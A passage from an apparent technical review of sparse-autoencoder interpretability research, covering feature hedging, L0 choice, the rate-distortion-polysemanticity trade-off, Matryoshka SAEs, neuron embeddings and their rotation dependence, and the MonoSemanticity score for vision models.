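Bussmann and colleagues describe a related fault, feature composition, in which an SAE learns a single latent for "red triangle" although "red" and "triangle" are separate features. The SAE then represents a red triangle with one active latent instead of two, so this saving doesn't require the concepts to form a hierarchy.

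### Hedging

In these cases sparsity rewards mixing, but reconstruction error can reward it too. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with SAEs that have too few latents. In its simplest experiments, the data contain two perpendicular features and the SAE has only one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other.

Suppose the first feature appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%, and the second never appears alone. A single latent uses the same unit-length direction as encoder and decoder. If that direction points exactly along the first feature, the squared error is 1 whenever the second is present and averages 0.10 over all inputs. Rotating the direction about 17 degrees towards the second feature makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the 30% and much better on the 10%, and the average falls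 to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the second feature appears only with the first, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often.

The same happens with features that are merely correlated, although a sparsity penalty can sometimes prevent it. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing one. When the features were independent, the latent did not mix them, but the decoder bias included the missing feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency.

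Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a language model by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of what was mixed into them once new latents can represent it. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had moved along those of the new latents, compared with random directions. They used the decoder because absorption by a new latent would instead change the old latents' encoder directions.

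Sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B showed hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far more of it at 4,096 and below. In one case, adding a latent for HTML stylesheets changed an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link a page to its stylesheet.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and narrowing it does the reverse.

### A wrongly set L0

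An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 perpendicular features whose occurrences were correlated. An average input contained 11 of them, a number they call the true L0. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned every feature. When the L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

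An SAE built by hand from the 50 correct directions and restricted to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with its mixed latents reached 2.73. The mixed latents reconstruct better because each can partly account for several features when it fires, whereas a correct latent accounts for only one. At any L0 below 11, the correct SAE scores worse than an incorrect one on the reconstruction-sparsity plot.

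Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved, for a simplified case, that the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Some small step towards mixing always lowers the error, so gradient descent leaves the correct solution even if it starts there. They saw this in a smaller toy model with a true L0 of 2, where training at an L0 of 1.8 made an initially correct SAE mix concepts. Raising L0 to the right value later can fail to fix the problem. When the true L0 was 11, an SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

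The true L0 of a language model's activations is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, reasoning that latents that mix in the same features will resemble one another. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes using a few latents worked best near that L0.

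Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if this estimate is right, they are too sparse. The evidence supports a lower limit on L0 better than an exact value. In one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the agreement with probes was weaker at high L0.

### A theory of the trade-off

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) give a single explanation for these faults. They draw on rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error one must accept to compress a signal to a given size. Their rate R is L0, their distortion D is the mean squared reconstruction error, and they add a third quantity, the polysemanticity P.

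P requires the true concept directions v₁, …, vₙ. For each of the SAE's m latents, with direction dᵢ, one computes the cosine similarity with every concept and keeps the largest square:

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(dᵢ, vₗ))

A latent that points along one concept, in either direction, contributes 0 to the sum, and one that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally contributes 0.5. P is a neuron-level measure averaged over the latents, except that it needs the ground truth. Like other neuron-level measures, it does not detect missing concepts, so P would be 0 even if every latent pointed along the same concept.

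The first result is a monotonicity theorem. It concerns the lowest rate that any SAE in a given class can achieve with distortion at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀. Making the limit P₀ stricter cannot lower this rate, because the SAEs that meet the stricter limit are a subset of those that meet the looser one, and the minimum over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. By the same argument, a stricter P₀ cannot reduce the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate.

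The theorem is very general, which also makes it weak. Its proof doesn't use the definition of P, so it would hold for any other property. It also allows the lowest rate to stay the same as monosemanticity increases. And it describes only the best SAEs in a class, so a trained SAE that isn't among the best might become more monosemantic without losing anything. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Mencattini and colleagues' summary of it, that more monosemanticity is never a free lunch.

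To find out how large the cost is, they make several assumptions:

- Each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present.
- The directions are perpendicular and have length 1.
- The SAE has no biases.
- A monosemantic SAE uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. The paper proves that this costs nothing under the other assumptions.
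- The SAE either reconstructs a concept completely or leaves it out.

For a monosemantic SAE that has one latent per represented concept and never reports an absent one, it follows that

D + R = the expected number of active concepts

When each concept has its own latent, an active concept either fires that latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is left out of the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. Lowering one therefore raises the other by the same amount. A mixed latent avoids this one-for-one tradeoff because it accounts for two concepts each time it fires.

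The assumption of perpendicular directions excludes superposition, the problem that SAEs were meant to solve. Mixing concepts gives a better trade-off between rate and distortion even in this easier case, but the size of the advantage may differ in real activations. Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, where the directions have to overlap. Penalising polysemanticity again led to a worse combination of rate and distortion.

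### Three concepts and two latents

Suppose that an SAE has two latents, both of which may fire at once, for three concepts i, j and k, and that i and j usually appear together. The paper works out this case in general form. A monosemantic SAE could have one latent for i and one for j. A mixed SAE could instead have one latent that fires when i and j are both present and writes both directions, and another that represents k. Each concept that an SAE misses adds 1 to its squared error.

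| Concepts present | Probability | Error of monosemantic SAE (i, j) | Error of mixed SAE (i and j together, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| i | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| j | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| i and k | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| j and k | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j and k | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| none | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.40 | 0.16 |

No other monosemantic pair has a lower error. Leaving out i or j instead of k would give an error of 0.42, because each is present on 42% of inputs.

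The mixed SAE also has a lower L0 than the monosemantic SAE, 0.74 against 0.84. Its joint latent fires on 34% of inputs and its k latent on 40%. For the monosemantic SAE, error (0.40) and L0 (0.84) add up to the expected number of active concepts, 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.40 = 1.24, as the identity requires. For the mixed SAE, they add up to only 0.90. The mixed SAE does better on both of the usual measures, error and L0, although its P is 0.25 (the average of 0.5 for the joint latent and 0 for the k latent) and the monosemantic SAE's is 0.

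No monosemantic SAE with two latents can match an error of 0.16. One with three latents can, but by the identity it would need an L0 of at least 1.24 − 0.16 = 1.08, nearly 1.5 times that of the mixed SAE.

A neuron-level measure without access to the true concepts might not detect any problem with the mixed SAE. The joint latent fires exactly when i and j are both present, so the description "i and j together" predicts it perfectly and would get a full autointerp score. The latent is polysemantic under P only because the list of true concepts has i and j as separate entries. Without such a list, it may be unclear whether "red triangle" is one concept or two.

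Without the all-or-nothing assumption, an ordinary latent pointing halfway between i and j would also fire, less strongly, when only one of them is present. Its reconstruction would then be half i and half j, with an error of 0.5 instead of 1. The average error would drop to 0.08 and L0 would rise to 0.90, but P would still be 0.25. Because this latent responds to either concept, it is polysemantic in the usual sense, and examples of text that activates it could reveal the problem.

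Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation, which *Feature Hedging* emphasises, is only a rough guide. Two common concepts can be independent and still occur together often. The disagreement probably comes from whether the SAE has biases. Without them, a latent has to account for the whole activation, including its average. In the hedging experiment with independent features, the decoder bias accounted for the missing feature's average, and the latent did not mix in the missing feature. Real SAEs have biases, so correlation may be the better guide for them.

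### Is the remedy in the data or the architecture?

Mencattini and colleagues conclude from their toy model that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires a change in the training data, "not the architecture or the optimizer". For instance, if the 30% of inputs in the example that contain only i and j became 15% with i alone and 15% with j alone, the mixed SAE's error would rise to 0.46 under the paper's assumptions. The best monosemantic pair would have an error of 0.27.

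Even in the example, this remedy would fail with ordinary latents, which can fire at reduced strength. The mixed SAE would still win by 0.23 to 0.27, because i and j still occur together on 4% of inputs. Some concepts also can't be separated by any choice of text. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so no text can show an SAE the word without its first letter.

The best test of the claim is a design that changes the training objective and leaves the data alone. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls, do this in order to reduce absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

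Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The early latents have to be useful without the later ones, which pushes them towards general concepts. If an early latent for "starts with S" went silent on "short" because a later latent covered that word, the early reconstructions would lose the letter and the total error would rise. Absorption no longer comes free.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with nested groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The Matryoshka SAEs used the same selection rule and were trained on the same data in the same order. The results at an L0 of 40 were as follows.

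| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The new objective cut absorption by a factor of about ten with no change in the data. It raised distortion, so the result is compatible with the monotonicity theorem and with the literal wording of the conclusion. But the reconstructions explained two percentage points less of the variance and training took about 50% longer, which most users would gladly accept. At higher values of L0, the language model performed about as well with the Matryoshka reconstructions as with the others. "Not the architecture" is therefore wrong as practical advice. The paper's closing section is more moderate and calls for work on architectures, optimisation and data together.

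The ranking of these two SAEs depends on the measure. The Matryoshka SAE does worse than BatchTopK on the reconstruction-sparsity frontier. When Bussmann and colleagues used autointerp to score 1,000 latents, the two SAEs' latents were about equally interpretable. Matryoshka's advantage appeared in tests of whether a known concept had a reliable latent, several of them from *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection of SAE tests.

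However, the absorption rate is not the same as P, and a lower rate does not mean that the mixing has gone. *Feature Hedging* notes that the first group in a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. When a general latent has few other latents to help reconstruct the activation, it will include some of the specific features that often occur with its concept. *HiPACE* (2026) has the same difficulty in theory. Its argument that the first latent recovers the general concept needs an extra assumption to make that latent align with the concept.

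Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder direction, while hedging adds some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested reconstruction its own weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction made the two effects roughly cancel, and the SAE learned almost exactly the right features.

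On Gemma 2 2B, they set each group's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger group. This worked better than either an ordinary SAE or an unweighted Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including one for feature splitting. They do not expect any single set of weights to balance the two effects for every feature.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka training reduces "hard" absorption, where the general latent is off when it should be on, but that SAEs trained this way are still prone to a "soft" form, which checking whether the latent is on or off would miss. It suggests that a less sparse SAE that behaves consistently may be more useful than a sparser one that doesn't. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also failed to fully reconstruct artificial data when features were correlated both within and between levels of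 a hierarchy. A design that builds its reconstruction with matching pursuit, an older algorithm, recovered the hierarchy in the same test.

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reduced absorption as the reason.

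## How do neuron embeddings measure polysemanticity?

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) proposes a neuron-level measure that uses only the vector that enters a neuron and the neuron's weights. Unlike the polysemanticity score P, it doesn't require a list of the true concepts, and unlike autointerp, it doesn't require a language model as judge. It works the same way for language and vision models, and for both neurons and SAE latents. Foote presented it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, partly as a tool for interpreting polysemantic neurons and partly to fill the gap in metrics for SAEs.

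### From weights to a score

To form its weighted sum, a neuron first multiplies each coordinate of its input vector h by the matching weight in w. Foote stops there and keeps the products as a vector:

e = h ⊙ w

Here ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and e is the neuron embedding of the input. Two inputs can have different products that add up to the same sum, so the neuron fires equally on both but for different reasons. Coordinates with a weight near zero contribute almost nothing to the embedding, however large they are in the input.

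The measure takes five steps:

1. Collect inputs that activate the neuron strongly.
2. Compute the neuron embedding of each one. In a language model, h is the vector at the token where the neuron fires most strongly.
3. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of embeddings. This is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a larger distance means less alike.
4. Put each input in its own cluster, then keep merging the two closest clusters until none are within 0.5 of each other. Foote calls the results feature clusters.
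5. Read the neuron's polysemanticity from the mean distance, the maximum distance and the number of clusters.

Take a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0), no bias, and three inputs.

| Input | Vector | Activation | Neuron embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0, 5) | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| b | (0, 2, 5) | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| c | (2, 0, −5) | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |

The embeddings of a and c are identical, and both are at distance 1 from b. The inputs therefore form two clusters, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.67 and a maximum of 1. The raw vectors instead place a close to b (0.14) and far from c (1.72), because the third coordinate dominates all three vectors. The neuron ignores that coordinate. It fires on a and c because of the first coordinate and on b because of the second, so the embeddings better explain why it fired.

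The three readings in step 5 can conflict. Suppose 98 of a neuron's 100 examples share one embedding and the other two share a perpendicular one. The maximum distance is 1 and there are two clusters, but the mean distance is only 0.04 because few pairs contain one example of each kind. With an even split, the mean would be 0.51. So a neuron can have a low mean even if it responds to a rare second concept, and a single odd example is enough to raise the maximum.

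### Feature clusters in GPT-2 small

Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, taking the first 100 instead of the strongest 100 to get more variety.

One neuron in the seventh of the model's twelve layers had six clusters, each with a recognisable theme. Two of them concerned numbers of events and were close together in the hierarchy of merges. Another neuron had two behaviours, one with almost 50 times as many examples as the other. Someone reading a few top examples would probably have called this neuron monosemantic. Clustering makes it practical to check many more examples, which reduces the risk of the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Some risk remains because behaviours below the 75% cut-off never enter the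 sample, so the neuron that outputs 10 on "dog" and 2 on "tax" would still appear to respond only to dogs.

To test the embeddings, Foote compared them with the raw vectors entering each neuron. The medians over all the neurons were as follows.

| Representation | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Neuron embeddings | 0.21 | 0.73 |

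Clusters of neuron embeddings are tighter and further apart than the clusters they are compared with. Foote takes this to mean that they contain fewer errors, and reports the same impression from looking at examples. The distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because merging stops at an average distance of 0.5, which by itself keeps average distances below 0.5 within clusters and above it between them. Distances are also measured separately in each representation, and multiplying by the weights can concentrate a vector in a few coordinates. This alone can push distances towards the extremes, whether or not the clusters match concepts better. A fair comparison would judge both sets of clusters by the same outside standard, such as people's ratings of the texts.

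The number of clusters is also an ambiguous sign of polysemanticity. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. Both kinds can have several clusters. The hierarchy of merges helps distinguish them, since related clusters should join at smaller distances. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that "shared meaning" has no agreed definition, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could merge separate clusters for knives, forks and spoons into one.

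### Training an SAE to score well

Foote also added the measure to the training of an SAE. The model studied was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The SAE had 512 latents and took the neurons' outputs as its input.

For each latent, training keeps a running average of the activation vectors on which the latent has fired. When the latent fires on a new image, the neuron-embedding loss is the cosine distance between the embedding made from this average and the one made from the new activation vector. Training sums these distances over all active latents and images, multiplies the total by a constant, and adds it to the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty. The loss is close to zero for a latent that fires on one kind of input and stays higher for one that alternates between two kinds. Foote switched the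 loss on after 200 steps, about 40% of the way through training, so that the latents could stabilize first.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With neuron-embedding loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Maximum distance between embeddings | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Dead latents | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Test images that activate a typical latent | 7 | 32 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
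| Latents active on an image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Drop in the network's accuracy, in percentage points | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The fall in distance shows that the loss can be minimised, but not that the latents became more monosemantic. The distance is also the training target, and a latent can reach a low distance while still responding to several concepts. If only one of its encoder weights is nonzero, the latent copies one neuron. All its embeddings then lie along the same axis, so the distance is 0 however polysemantic that neuron is. Foote does not report whether the encoder weights became more concentrated in this way.

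The second SAE is worse on both of the usual measures. It reconstructs less accurately and has about 47 active latents per image instead of 12, which is a lot for a layer of 64 neurons. Under the trade-off described by Mencattini and colleagues, a real gain in monosemanticity could worsen both measures, but so could poor training.

The fall in dead latents is more informative, because the loss applies only to latents that fire and so does not target dead ones directly. Foote had no confirmed explanation for the fall. It may result from the lower sparsity, since an SAE that uses four times as many latents per image has more chances to use each one. Training an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty weak enough that 9.1% of its latents were active would have tested whether lower sparsity alone explains the fall.

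Foote tentatively suggests that the new latents are easier to interpret, and describes them as broader. One of them responds to lines and curves across the middle of the image. It makes the network more likely to answer 9, but also 6 and 4, and to a lesser extent 7 and 8. The latent could represent a single visual concept or a loose grouping of strokes that happen to cross the same part of the image, and we cannot tell which from its mean distance of 0.01.

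### The same neuron in rotated coordinates

A more basic difficulty is that the measure depends on the axes in which the vectors are written, although the neuron's activation does not. For any rotation matrix R,

(Rw) · (Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w · h

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Rotating the weights and the inputs together therefore leaves every activation unchanged. The dot product of two neuron embeddings has a different form:

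e · e′ = Σᵢ wᵢ² hᵢ h′ᵢ

Each coordinate contributes to this sum in proportion to its squared weight. A rotation mixes coordinates with different weights, so it generally changes the sum and therefore the cosine distance.

In the example, rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, so that (x, y, z) becomes ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2, z). The weights become (√2, 0, 0), and the inputs become

a = (√2, −√2, 5), b = (√2, √2, 5), c = (√2, −√2, −5)

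The activation is still √2 × √2 = 2 in each case. But all three embeddings are now (2, 0, 0), so the distance between a and b has fallen from 1 to 0. By this measure, a neuron that had two clusters is now perfectly monosemantic, even though it responds to the same inputs as before.

Another rotation makes the three weights equal. The embeddings are then the rotated inputs multiplied by a constant. Neither rotation nor scaling changes the angles between inputs, so the distances are the same as those between the raw vectors.

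| Axes | Weights | Distance a–b | Distance a–c | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | a and c; b |
| First two rotated by 45 degrees | (1.41, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | a, b and c |
| Rotated to make the weights equal | (0.82, 0.82, 0.82) | 0.14 | 1.72 | a and b; c |

The same neuron thus gets three different groupings. For any neuron, some rotation puts all the weight on one axis, so that all inputs with a positive weighted sum are at distance 0 from each other. Another rotation spreads the weight evenly and restores the raw distances.

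A typical rotation comes closer to the second case. Averaged over all rotations, the dot product of two embeddings is proportional to

h · h′ + 2(ŵ · h)(ŵ · h′)

where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1. This is the raw dot product with extra weight on the component along w. Inputs that activate the neuron strongly all have a large component in that direction, so the extra term makes them look more alike whatever concepts they contain. If the axes were arbitrary, neuron embeddings would have little of the selectivity that they show in the original example.

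The same problem affects SAE latents. In the earlier example, an SAE has three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a layer with two neurons. Each latent stands for one concept and fires when that concept is present alone or with one of the others. The latents differ only by a rotation. Yet the first latent, whose direction (1, 0) lies along an axis, has a mean distance of 0 and one cluster. The second, with direction (−0.5, 0.87), has a mean distance of 0.73 and two clusters, as a polysemantic latent might.

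The three latents look alike when measured with raw vectors, but the mean distance of 0.83 makes them all look polysemantic. Doubling one coordinate of every input and halving the matching weight changes the raw distances, even though the activation and the neuron embedding stay the same.

### Which axes mean something

How much this matters depends on whether the layer's axes have a special status. The residual stream of a language model is the clearest case where, in theory, they don't. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating those matrices can cancel a rotation of the stream. The neurons in Foote's GPT-2 test get their inputs from the residual stream, after normalisation.

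Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a language model with 200 million parameters, using a form of normalisation that does not depend on the axes. They then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's loss barely changed, because the rotation leaves the model's function intact, but it would have changed the neuron embeddings throughout the model.

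Trained models do not treat all axes alike, however. In a model of the same size, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many coordinates. The researchers provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards changes the model Adam produces, but not the one plain gradient descent produces. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam also trains language-model architectures less well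 after a random rotation of the parameters.

The axes of the residual stream are not wholly arbitrary, but this does little to justify neuron embeddings, because an axis can matter to the training algorithm without representing a concept. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained models with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream, the extreme coordinates disappeared and the models performed just as well. Extreme coordinates may even distort comparisons between embeddings. A coordinate 20 times as large as the rest contributes 400 times as much to the dot product of two embeddings, unless the neuron gives it a small weight. If that coordinate is large on most inputs, unrelated inputs will look similar.

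McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that independently trained language models compute the same function in residual-stream coordinates that differ by a nearly random rotation. One rotation, fitted on a single batch of activations, was enough to transfer SAE latents from one model to another. This result and the extreme coordinates could both be true if training singles out a few axes and leaves the rest arbitrary. A transferred latent could then respond to the same text in both models but have a different neuron-embedding score in each.

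Neuron outputs are a better setting because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). No later rotation can recover the lost values, so the choice of axes in this layer affects what the network computes. The MNIST SAE took neuron outputs as its input, as did the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained on their small language model.

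Even there, a meaningful axis may not stand for one concept. If two concepts activate the same polysemantic neurons, a latent that reads those neurons will have similar embeddings for both. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) likewise argues that each neuron and residual-stream coordinate already mixes unrelated features. Neuron embeddings therefore work best when different concepts reach a unit through different neurons, but superposition largely prevents this.

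### Later uses

Foote left tests on SAEs for language models to future work, and no published study appears to have run them. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of such SAEs in 2026, but they judged monosemanticity with a form of autointerp.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to Foote's work, though it does not cite Foote. It uses the same product of a unit's weights and inputs for a different purpose, which is to split a polysemantic unit into several subunits. It clusters these products over many activating examples, then divides the weights among the subunits so that each mainly uses the inputs that matter for one cluster. The subunits' outputs add up exactly to the original unit's output. The inputs in *DUNE* are neuron outputs, whose axes are not arbitrary.

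Their experiments on the vision model DINOv2 include the outside check that the GPT-2 test lacked. They compared DUNE with units built by clustering the model's raw activations and with a random division of the weights.

| Method | Similarity of top images in the model's own space | Correlation with one concept, estimated by a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Random division | 36% | 0.13 |
| Clusters of raw activations | 80% | 0.26 |
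| DUNE | 65% | 0.34 |

The raw-activation method scores much higher than DUNE when the score is based on the model's own representation, but lower when a separate model judges which concepts are in the images. Three vision-language models that compared sets of top images also preferred DUNE. These results support Foote's idea that the product of weights and inputs carries more information about a unit's behaviour than raw vectors do. They also show that a score can be very misleading when it comes from the same space as the clusters. The comparison isn't a clean test of the product, though, because the raw-activation method also builds its units differently.

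Other methods use a separate model. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses an outside embedding model to cluster the text that activates a neuron, and *PURE* (2024) used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to check how well it had split vision neurons. Distances in these separate models do not depend on the axes of the model under study, but they can separate inputs by differences that the neuron ignores. Foote used only the studied model's own vectors and weights to avoid this risk.

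In language models, the results for DUNE are mixed. On one layer of Google's Gemma 3 270M, the average autointerp score rose from 62% for the original units to 76% for the subunits, compared with 81% for the best SAE. In intruder detection, where chance is 20%, the subunits scored 21% and the original units 20%. When Bağcı and colleagues counted a subunit as active only above 75% of its maximum, the subunits' intruder score rose to 38%, compared with 43% for a BatchTopK SAE under the same rule. Foote's GPT-2 examples also came from above that cut-off, so their tidy clusters may likewise reveal little about what those neurons do at lower activations.

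## Can a unit be scored by how alike its inputs are?

Neuron embeddings depend on the axes of the model under study. A score can avoid this dependence by using a separate model to measure how alike two inputs are. If the images that activate a unit resemble one another, the unit probably responds to one concept. This test doesn't require anyone to name the concept or label the images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define the MonoSemanticity score.

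### The MonoSemanticity score

The score needs a large, varied set of images and an image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector. Pach and colleagues mainly used the encoder DINOv2, with 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest on any image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each pair of images n and m then has a weight, which is the product of the two rescaled activations aₙ and aₘ, and a similarity sₙₘ, which is the cosine similarity of the encoder's two vectors. The score is the weighted average similarity:

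MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a unit's rescaled activation is 1 on an orange, 0.8 on a banana, 0.2 on a round clock and 0 on every other image.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange, banana | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.560 |
| orange, clock | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| banana, clock | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.596 |

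The score is 0.596 / 1.16, or 0.51. It would be 0.7 without the clock, and 0.28 if the clock activated the unit as strongly as the orange does. An earlier version of the paper divided by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That formula would give a score near zero to a latent that fires on few images, however alike the images were, so the later formula is better.

### Neurons and latents in CLIP

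Pach and colleagues tested several vision models, but most of their results concern CLIP. Their SAEs had about 20 active latents per image. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer.

| Units | Best score | Worst score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| SAE as wide as the layer | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 4 times as wide | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 74% |
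| 16 times as wide | 0.91 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 78% |
| 64 times as wide | 1.00 | −0.12 | 0.13 | 78% |

In all five layers tested, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent scored at least 0.57, even in SAEs no wider than the layer. But the neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform, averaging 0.0135 in every layer with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so the gap may not be strong evidence that latents are more monosemantic.

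The rescaling probably explains this. CLIP's "neurons" here are coordinates that can be negative or positive, so an ordinary image is likely to be near the middle of the range instead of at 0. Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 on parrots, which make up 1% of the images, and about 0.5 on nearly everything else. Pairs of parrots then carry only 0.04% of the total weight. If pairs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0.01, the neuron scores 0.01. Setting its output to zero on everything except parrots would raise the score to 0.8 without changing its strongest activations.

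A dense neuron's score is therefore close to the average similarity of all the images, whatever the neuron responds to. It fits this explanation that the same neurons scored 0.48 on average when Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model in place of DINOv2, because CLIP gives even unrelated images a high similarity. Comparing latents with neurons on this score mostly shows that latents are sparse, as they are designed to be.

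Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar effect of sparsity with a different measure. They trained SAEs on vectors that summarise satellite images and counted how many groups of mapped concepts, such as water or cropland, each unit tracked. On one set of vectors, 88% of latents tracked at most one of the 20 groups, while the median raw coordinate tracked 12. They also trained a control SAE with random, fixed decoder directions, so that only the encoder could learn. Its latents also tracked far fewer groups than the raw coordinates did. Benson and colleagues conclude that tracking few groups follows from sparsity.

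As an SAE gets wider, its best score rises, but its average score peaks at four times the layer's width and then falls. The widest SAE in the table has 49,152 latents, so an average latent fires on only about 23 of the 50,000 test images. If a latent fires on two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, which can be close to 1 for near-duplicates and negative for unrelated images. This may be why the range of scores widens at both ends. Pach and colleagues point out that the number of latents above any given score keeps growing with width, even while their share of the total falls.

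Greater sparsity raised the average score more clearly. In SAEs as wide as the layer, it was 0.07 with 50 active latents per image, 0.16 with 20 and 0.37 with one. But the SAE with one active latent explained only 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for the one with 50. An SAE that represents each image with a single latent does little more than sort images into groups, and a score based on similarity within groups will favour it.

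### Agreement with people

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids at a time, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit. The units were CLIP neurons and latents from three SAEs. People chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 71 participants and covered 1,000 pairs of units. Each pair received three answers, and the majority decided the result.

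The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% (chance is 50%) when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. Scores computed with CLIP's vectors agreed with people about as often as those computed with DINOv2's.

This is good evidence that the encoders measure the similarity that people see in photographs. It is weaker evidence about monosemanticity, because people were asked about similarity and saw only each unit's strongest activations. Competing SAEs also tend to have average scores within 0.1 of each other. A difference that small can still be real, because averaging over thousands of latents removes random errors, but averaging does not remove an encoder's bias toward or against a certain kind of latent.

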